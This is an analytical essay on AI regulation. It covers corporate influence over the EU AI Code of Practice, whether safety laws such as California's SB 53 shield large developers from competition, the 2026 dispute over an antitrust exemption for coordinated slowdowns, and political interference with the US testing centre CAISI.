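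Standards bodies can affect companies' legal duties more directly. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and leaves the technical detail to European standards committees. A company that meets an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. Unlike most charities, companies can afford to send engineers to years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of the main European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. Auditors, who depend on companies for fees, are open to similar pressure.

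### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to catalogue these channels. The researchers listed 27 patterns, including lobbying, the revolving door, sponsorship of events and "ethics washing", and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection they had built themselves. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the AI Act. The researchers found 249 instances. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion or strained interpretation of existing laws. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

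The number depends heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles they had collected themselves and 3% of the Reuters reports. The revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The coding also took a good deal of judgement. Two people read each article separately. They picked exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any label they could not agree on.

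Many of the patterns Birhane and colleagues describe would not be capture as Wei and colleagues define it. A company that ignores copyright law, exaggerates what its product can do or complains of unfair treatment has not necessarily changed any official's decision. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so their work is more useful as a list of things to investigate than as a count of captured policies.

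### The European code: what companies asked for and what they got

Showing that AI companies influenced a policy requires comparing their requests with its drafts and final text. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to allowing this comparison. The AI Act describes the duties of model developers in broad terms, and the Code fills in the details. Signing the Code is voluntary but gives a company a recognised way to show that it is following the law.

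Euronews (2025) reports that the European Commission appointed 13 experts in September 2024 to write the Code, and that about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. The experts published three drafts by March 2025 and the final text in July, two months late.

Companies had more access than the other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, describes separate workshops for the companies that make the models. It also quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the Commission again gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end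 of the process. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) reports that the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman that consultancies helping with the drafting had conflicts of interest.

Some of the companies' requests were public. In March 2025, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, objected to the third draft's rules on copyright and external risk assessment. In early July, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses.

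| What companies wanted | What the EU adopted |
|---|---|
| No burdensome outside assessments | The Code requires outside evaluation of the most capable models. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for developers that look for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one |
| Lighter copyright duties | The final Code drops a measure on checking datasets obtained from others. Developers must still respect websites' opt-outs when they collect data |
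| A pause for general-purpose models | None. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine began a year later, as planned |
| A pause for high-risk uses | A delay, through a 2026 amendment |

The table does not show what human rights groups lost. Birhane and colleagues write that successive drafts weakened the Code until its human rights protections became optional, which is close to accurate. The final Code requires every signatory with a model in the highest-risk class to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. These companies must also consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but they decide for themselves whether any is serious enough to assess in full.

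Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players* reports that CCIA Europe still called the finished Code disproportionate. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed it anyway, but Meta refused. Judging by Peltzman's model, CCIA Europe's complaint is weak evidence that the companies lost.

The companies did better with the AI Act itself. In July 2025 the Commission said it would not delay enforcement "at this time", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Four months later it proposed the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which would postpone the high-risk rules by up to 16 months and lighten several other duties. The EU adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026, less than a month before the main high-risk rules were due to apply. The amendment's full title, as given in *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under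 the AI Act, describes the change as a "simplification".

Critics say the Commission simply adopted the industry's demand. The delay did follow the demand, but other pressures also encouraged it. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had blamed heavy regulation for Europe's weak growth. American pressure for deregulation also affected the EU's priorities, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance systems.

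The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards were late and that companies could not be expected to follow rules whose details did not exist. In 2024, one of the European experts in Wei and colleagues' study had suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing the standards committees down. If so, those companies helped create the justification for the delay. No public evidence shows that they did, and such committees are slow even without interference.

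The European record therefore shows that companies had privileged access and that some changes they wanted were made, but not that the access caused the changes. The clearest concession, the delay, mostly concerns uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and frontier developers still had to meet their own duties on time. A stronger test would compare each company's private submissions with the passages that changed and the drafters' reasons for changing them, but some of those submissions are still confidential.

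### Expertise, and influence from outside the industry

Officials have a good reason to listen to companies. The 13 European experts could hardly have written workable testing rules without asking the people who run the tests. An agency that avoided talking to developers might miss a danger that their engineers could easily have described. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, several of whom had fought cybercrime for the government. The witnesses gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited their employer.

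Officials' need for expertise justifies asking companies questions, including in private when the answers contain trade secrets or security details. It is a poor reason to let companies comment in a closed final round or to keep their policy arguments confidential, because other participants might correct those arguments if they saw them.

Companies and their allies reply that AI safety groups use the same methods. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen fellows working on technology policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which describes itself as non-partisan, arranged many of the placements. Critics accused the network of agenda-setting, much as the experts accused companies, saying that it drew officials' attention to speculative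 catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing.

Other groups have money at stake. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that professions threatened by AI, such as law, teaching and medicine, could gain influence over a central AI regulator and might want it to slow down their competition. The music industry's main American trade group already paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, rivalling Nvidia's spending, according to Bloomberg Government.

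Foundations and campaign groups that pay for government posts are not the regulated industry, so their influence is not regulatory capture in the strict sense. The public could still be worse off if officials adopted a bad rule to please them. A foundation usually has less to gain from a rule than a company does, but its funder may also have invested in an AI company. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic. The same disclosure rule should therefore apply to every outside organisation that pays for a government post, whether it sells AI or campaigns against it.

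The two sides are far from equal in lobbying, however. Industry organisations hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite. Some of the companies lobby for more oversight, and safety groups have wealthy backers too, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

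## Do safety rules protect large AI companies from competition?

When a large AI company lobbies for more oversight, critics often suspect that it wants rules its smaller rivals cannot afford. The suspicion applies Stigler's theory to safety law, and it rests on four claims:

1. Complying with safety rules has fixed costs, which are much the same for a small company as for a large one.
2. Large companies can bear those costs more easily.
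3. Large companies therefore seek such rules.
4. The rules do not benefit the public enough to make up for the lost competition.

If only the claims about cost are true, safety rules reduce competition by accident, which is not capture.

### What compliance costs a small company

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities, hire an outside auditor and publish the results, and this costs each developer $2 million a year. A company with $20 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, and a company with $20 billion would spend 0.01%. The large company probably has more models to test, but even if it spent ten times as much, it would spend only 0.1% of its revenue.

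Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, offers some evidence. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 websites as enforcement began in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. The law increased Google's and Facebook's market share even though American technology companies had lobbied to weaken it, so a rule can favour large companies that did not want it.

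Some safety rules would shut out open-weight developers of any size. These developers publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run or alter it. Dean Ball notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that they usually cannot monitor the model's users. They also cannot recall the model once it is published. If a rule required developers to monitor users or recall a dangerous model, OpenAI could comply at modest expense, but an open-weight developer, even one as rich as Meta, could not comply.

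### What changes when small companies are exempt

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A revenue exemption like this changes the result of the $2 million example.

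| Annual revenue | Share spent on compliance, no exemption | Share spent, exempt up to $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 0 |
| $499 million | 0.4% | 0 |
| $501 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The smallest company now has a slight advantage over the largest. The company that has just crossed the threshold is worst off, because the share it spends is about 40 times the largest company's.

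A costlier law would give companies just below the $500 million revenue threshold a reason to stay there. Suppose compliance costs $25 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. A company with $500 million in revenue would have to reach $625 million before the extra profit covered the cost of compliance. By discouraging that growth, the exemption would protect the largest companies from their closest challengers rather than from startups. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that unusually many French companies had just under 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin. Successful AI developers may grow too fast for this incentive to matter much. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion in the first eight months of 2025.

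Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet on sale would escape California's heaviest duties, however capable its model. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes to close this gap by covering companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A draft House bill instead adds a lower revenue tier. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a company that trains a frontier model would count as a "frontier developer" above $50 million in revenue and a "large" one above $500 million.

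Computing thresholds go out of date in two ways. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold eventually covers smaller companies. Ball warns that these companies may be unable to comply. Training methods also improve, so a dangerous model may need less computing than the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of California's threshold, and performed nearly as well as leading American models of the time. Ball would regulate companies instead of models, and California's revenue test partly does this.

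### Who made the accusation

Open-weight developers were among the first to accuse their rivals of using regulation to limit competition. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were attempting regulatory capture. He warned that if their talk of catastrophe succeeded, a few companies would control AI. Meta had its own stake because it was giving away models that competed with those companies' products.

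Two years later, in October 2025, the accusation came from the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that SB 53, which the company had endorsed, exempted developers with less than $500 million in revenue. He also said that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and that it would make no sense for the company to harm startups, since tens of thousands of them were its customers. The exemption is a good answer for SB 53 specifically. The argument about customers is weaker, because most startups that buy Anthropic's models do not compete with the company.

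In June 2026 Anthropic asked for much more than disclosure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that government be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that fails safety tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance, and such accusations soon followed. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compared the plan to letting drug companies design an approval process so costly that no generic drug could reach the market.

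### What the companies asked for in actual bills

Large AI companies have mostly opposed strict safety bills or tried to weaken them. If they wanted safety rules as a barrier to competitors, one would expect them to have supported those bills.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, which would have been a kind of barrier to competitors. But OpenAI had already urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act, and by May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

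The clearest test was California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have done almost no harm to startups and left the burden on the largest developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta argued against it. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

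Anthropic then supported SB 53 and, by Amodei's account, similar laws in New York and Illinois. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or European agreements. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's own plan for federal law, published in 2026, described the pre-emption of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors needed to make federal oversight work. A company that wanted a strict law to keep out rivals would have most reason to spell out how that oversight would work.

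The laws that passed fit the same pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Large developers could accept these laws because they already did much of what the laws required. A new competitor would have to start from nothing, which is the best remaining argument that even modest laws help incumbents. California's revenue threshold, however, postpones most of that work until the competitor is large.

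Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use the language of safety to avoid regulation. They describe how model evaluations, alignment techniques and open releases can steer officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Technologies sold as protecting privacy, such as synthetic data, can also help a company argue that existing data laws do not apply to it. Yew and Judge do not measure how often safety work has changed a law, but their argument fits most companies' record on bills better than Sacks' accusation does. Anthropic's record is mixed, since it sought a weaker version of SB 1047 and later proposed stricter rules than Congress was considering.

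### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

In September 2026 the debate turned from laws that companies might want to agreements they might make with each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, though he acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief said that talks with Anthropic and Google had been going on for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

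American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even for a good motive. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless, unsafe work, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger. An agreement among AI companies to slow down because racing is unsafe would face much the same objection. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

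Officials reacted with suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies sought a broad exemption from Congress and regulators, and that the administration called the request "moat-digging" in October. The idea also had support in Congress, where senators had pursued a narrow version earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

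Opponents of big business were also critical. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on its terms. Suppose three leading companies agree to wait six months before training their next models, and a fourth company is six months behind. If the fourth company stays out of the agreement, it catches up. If the agreement instead caps capability until better safeguards exist, the fourth company can join and still catch up. But if everyone must improve at the same slower rate, the leaders keep their lead and save money. Ferguson's worry about combining an exemption with regulation applies most strongly to this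 last case, because regulation could impose the slower rate on companies that never agreed to it.

Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics can take this as an admission, but it is also the ordinary reason for acting together, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. Anthropic has since taken one of the proposed steps alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders given much the same access as employees so they can check its safety practices. This is some evidence that the proposal was sincere, but letting evaluators in does not by itself slow a company down.

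The companies may not need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge their proposed plan. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law allows more cooperation than the debate suggests. Ball proposes that the government or another third party pass safety information between companies so they don't have to deal with each other directly.

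Case-by-case review would let officials approve shared tests or warnings about attacks while rejecting a limit on everyone's progress, but it would not remove the legal risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit that already accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers.

### Disclosure, licensing and who runs the system

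A rule that reduces competition may still be worth having. Drug approval keeps some companies out of the market, but few people would abolish it for that reason. Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, argues that industry insiders are likely to capture many of the safety rules now under discussion, and that this is a reason to be sceptical of them. He also suggests ways to reduce the risk, so his argument is as much about how to design rules as about whether to have them. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further, arguing that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench its largest companies, and that courts should rely on general law such as liability for harm.

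The conservative commentator Erick Erickson writes in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) that audits are a fixed cost, while the cost of liability grows with a product's use. He adds that Amodei called for audits in his September essay without mentioning liability. Under Anthropic's June framework, however, complying with federal rules would not give companies immunity from state liability law. Lawsuits usually come after the harm, and they also have fixed costs, since a small company needs a lawyer as much as a large one does.

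The entry-barrier argument is weak against disclosure duties that apply only to the largest developers. These duties cost a new company nothing until it grows large enough to be covered, and they give officials little power to favour anyone, so even a small public benefit could justify them. But that benefit is not guaranteed. Amodei, drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary policy, warns that requirements of little value can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort.

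Licensing could more easily protect established companies, because it can delay a newcomer for months while they go on selling the models they already have, and because someone must decide when the newcomer is safe enough. Anthropic's framework offers several limits on that power. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as an inadequate outside evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger. It might have to ask a court to impose any penalty, and it would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. These limits would make favouritism harder, but a newcomer would still have to pay for the evaluation and wait for the result.

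The argument is strongest when established companies run the licensing themselves. In North Carolina, practising dentists held most of the seats on the state board that regulated dentistry. When other businesses began whitening teeth at lower prices, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them and others to stop, and the new businesses left the market. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board could not claim the state's immunity from antitrust law, because the state had not actively supervised it.

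Frontier AI could get a similar arrangement. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed with industry a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can expel a firm from the business, but the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. Without a comparable check, the largest AI developers could decide what a new competitor must do before selling a model.

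## What politicisation is, and the case of the US testing centre

Giving a government agency the final decision on licences would keep that power from the largest AI companies, but it would also expose those decisions to influence from politicians. The risk is politicisation, in which oversight serves officeholders or a party instead of its legal purpose. Political scientists often use the word more neutrally to mean any increase in the share of posts that a president fills, and such an increase can be harmless.

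### Appointments, findings and enforcement

Presidents may fill an agency's top posts with people who share their views, and nearly all do. They politicise appointments when they demand loyalty in jobs that the law requires to be filled on merit, or replace officials to get a different answer from the agency. In 2008 the Justice Department's investigators found that aides to the attorney general had considered applicants' politics when hiring career prosecutors and immigration judges, which federal law forbids.

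Politicians can also change an agency's findings, delay them or keep them from the public. In September 2019 President Trump tweeted that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit Alabama, and the National Weather Service's Birmingham office soon told residents it would not. Five days later the service's parent agency, part of the Commerce Department, issued an unsigned statement criticising the Birmingham forecasters. A later investigation found that the agency's acting head had violated its policy on scientific integrity.

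Enforcement becomes political when it is selective, meaning that an agency acts against one party but leaves alone others in the same position. In 1972 an aide to President Nixon gave the commissioner of the Internal Revenue Service a list of political opponents to investigate. The commissioner took it to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Selective enforcement is hard to prove because each case can look sound by itself. Some people on the list, for example, may have owed tax.

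### Four tests and a thought experiment

Voters elect governments partly to change what agencies do, so an instruction from above is not suspicious in itself. Four questions help to distinguish democratic control from politicisation:

- Is the instruction general, so that it applies to every company in the same position?
- Is it public, so that voters and the companies can read it?
- Is it reasoned, on grounds that the law recognises and evidence can check?
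- Is it open to review by someone outside the chain of command, such as a court, who can have it corrected?

Suppose a new president thinks the testing agency has neglected biological risks. The president publishes an order to test every large model for them and explains why, and any company can challenge the order in court. The order passes all four tests, even if the agency's scientists think it foolish. Now suppose a presidential aide phones the head of testing about Halden, the invented company whose model is good at breaking into networks, and asks for the report on it to wait until after the election. That request fails all four tests, even if the report was running late anyway.

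Some legitimate instructions fail one or two of the tests. If spies learn that a foreign government is about to steal one company's model, officials have to deal with that company alone and in secret. Review by a judge or inspector with a security clearance then matters more than usual, because the public cannot examine the decision. A bad instruction can also pass the tests. A published rule for "developers with over $5 billion in revenue and no defence contract" is worded generally but might apply to only one company.

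An investigator can get closer to the motive by asking whether the decision would have been the same if the company had backed the other party. This test applies to favours as well as punishments. Nobody can rerun the decision, so the investigator has to compare it with the closest real case, perhaps the treatment of a rival with a similar model and a better relationship with the president.

The thought experiment does not detect politicisation that treats every company alike. For example, an official who withholds all bad test results before an election favours no company over another. For decisions about publishing findings, a more useful question is whether the official would have published the result if it had made the government look good.

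### Should elected leaders control the experts?

The case for political control starts from the fact that test results do not settle what the government should do. Suppose Halden's model breaks into a simulated hospital network in three of 100 attempts. Experts can measure that rate, but whether it justifies a six-week delay depends on how much the country should give up to avoid a small risk, and an expert's opinion on that question deserves no more weight than anyone else's. Voters who dislike the answer can remove a president but not a civil servant. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that presidential direction makes agencies more effective and, because the public can see who is responsible, more accountable.

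Experts may have their own loyalties. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that a technology adviser to President Biden used a little-known law to hire staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. The adviser and the staff had ties to a nonprofit whose funder was a major investor in Anthropic. These facts do not prove that anyone acted on Anthropic's behalf, and the article is not about the testing centre. But a president who inherits an office staffed this way has some reason to want different people in it.

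One argument against political control is that elections are a poor way to hold leaders accountable for any single policy. Voters choose once every four years between candidates who differ on hundreds of issues, and a second-term president cannot run again. Leaders may also care more about next month's headlines than about a disaster that might happen after they leave office.

Voters can judge a government's AI policy only if they know what the tests found. A leader who controls the findings therefore weakens the accountability that was supposed to justify political control.

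So elected leaders should set an agency's priorities and decide how much risk is acceptable, while specialists measure what the models do and report it accurately. Many people on both sides could accept that division. It leaves some hard questions open, such as who decides whether to publish a finding that might help attackers.

### How politicians build control into an agency

Politicians can weaken an agency before it opens. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe argued that American agencies are often ineffective because the people who design them want different things, and some want the agency to fail. A law usually needs votes from people who oppose its purpose, and in exchange they ask for divided authority, slow procedures and many chances to appeal.

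The 1970 law on workplace safety is one of Moe's examples. Unions wanted the Labor Department to write the rules, inspect workplaces and punish violations. Business groups wanted to split up those powers. Congress gave rules and inspections to the Labor Department, research to an institute in the health department, and appeals to a separate commission.

Moe's more surprising claim is that an agency's supporters handicap it too. They know that their opponents will win an election some day and take charge of the agency, so they protect it by writing detailed requirements and deadlines into the law, which leave a hostile official little discretion. But the same rules bind friendly officials, who may be unable to adapt when the technology changes.

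In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast described a more useful role for procedure, which is to help legislators control agencies. Legislators cannot watch every decision an agency makes, and they may not have the votes to reverse a decision after it is made. So they require the agency to announce its plans, take comments and give reasons. Anyone the plan would hurt then has time to complain to a legislator before the decision is final.

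Procedural rules about who has to prove what can also favour one outcome. An American drug company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under the 1976 law on toxic chemicals, the government had to show that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it, and it restricted very few. A legislature that placed the burden of proof on Halden would get more delays than one that placed it on the agency, even with the same staff and tests.

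This form of political control passes the four tests because legislators set the procedure openly and for everyone. Groups that are powerful when the law passes can write the procedure in their own favour, so it is not neutral. But it makes secret interference harder. If an agency must publish its evidence and reasons, staff who change a result because an aide phoned to demand it are left with a decision they cannot explain.

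### Do political appointees run programmes worse?

In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), the political scientist David Lewis tested whether political control makes government programmes perform worse. The title refers to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which began to replace patronage with hiring on merit. Lewis compared federal programmes run by political appointees with those run by career managers. He used the scores, from 0 to 100, that President George W. Bush's budget office gave to about 600 programmes. Half of each score depended on results, and the rest on purpose, planning and management.

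Programmes under appointees scored about five points lower than those under career managers after Lewis allowed for other differences between the programmes. The gap is modest, as the budget office rated scores of 50 to 69 "adequate" and 70 to 84 "moderately effective", so five points would leave most programmes in the same band. On average, appointees had more education and more management experience outside government. Career managers had usually worked in the same bureau before and stayed longer in the job, and both were associated with higher scores.

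Lewis could not assign managers at random. A president may send appointees to programmes that are already in trouble, which would make the appointees look worse than they are. The graders also worked for the president and might have marked down programmes he disliked, but they had good reason to be kind to his appointees, which would have narrowed the gap. The scores also do not measure whether a manager followed the voters' wishes, which is the main argument for having appointees. The finding about tenure is probably the most relevant to a testing agency, because a director who leaves after a few months has had little time to learn the job.

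### The testing centre, from 2023 to 2025

President Biden's administration set up the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in November 2023. By early 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had agreed to work with it, according to Fortune (2025), though Elon Musk's companies had not. Congress did not pass a law defining the institute's work, so Moe's bargain between its friends and enemies never took place. The institute was still weak, because it had no power over companies and a new president could change its mission without asking Congress.

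In February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office, Fortune reported that planned layoffs of federal workers on probation might destroy the institute, since most of its staff were new enough to still be on probation. The institute survived, and in June the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

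People who valued the old mission disliked this, but the new government had changed the agency's priorities openly and given its reasons. The centre's work also changed less than its new name suggested. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that observers had expected the centre to turn from safety to accelerating AI, yet it kept testing models. It published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot AI's model was the best yet from a Chinese developer but still behind the leading American ones.

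### Collin Burns's four days as director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An unnamed Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join. A spokesman said Fall would bring the scientific leadership the centre needed.

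The Washington Post gave a different reason, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. It reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also says that the White House stepped in, and attributes the decision partly to the White House's antipathy towards Anthropic. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

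A past job at Anthropic could be a legitimate concern, because the centre tests Anthropic's models and a recent employee might favour the company or own shares in it. But the same concern would apply to OpenAI, where Burns had also worked. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July. Officials could also have let Burns take the job and kept him out of decisions about Anthropic.

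If the Post was right, Burns would probably have kept the job had his last employer been on better terms with the president. That would be politicisation of an appointment, even though the administration was free to choose someone else. Commerce's explanation neither confirms nor rules out the Post's account, and Fall's experience managing government science was a real qualification.

### The order to stop publishing

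In an early May statement on the centre's wider testing work with companies, Fall said that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential". Transformer reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website on the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation.

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the executive order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The sources said that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and that the reason was growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's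 Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The centre continued to publish some work. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July, is about a Chinese open-weight model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published the same month, was a joint assessment with the centre's British counterpart. In November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains by using a model.

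The July reports are some evidence that politicians were not dictating the centre's conclusions. The centre found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, which was unwelcome news for an administration that wanted America to lead.

The reports also make the security argument for the pause harder to assess. A detailed account of how a model attacks a network could help criminals, so officials have good reason to withhold some findings. But the centre publicly reported that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, allow it to help develop cyberattacks. It is hard to see why a similar summary about an American model would be more dangerous.

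One possible answer is that American companies voluntarily let the centre test their models and might stop if it published embarrassing results. In that case the silence would protect the companies too, and might reflect capture as much as politicisation. However, OpenAI had called for a stronger centre the week before the Journal's report.

Another possible motive is rivalry between officials, since an official who takes work from another department may simply want more influence. Some in the administration told the Journal that the executive order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, which also relies on unnamed sources, describes a deepening clash that month between Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, over who should lead the government's response to AI.

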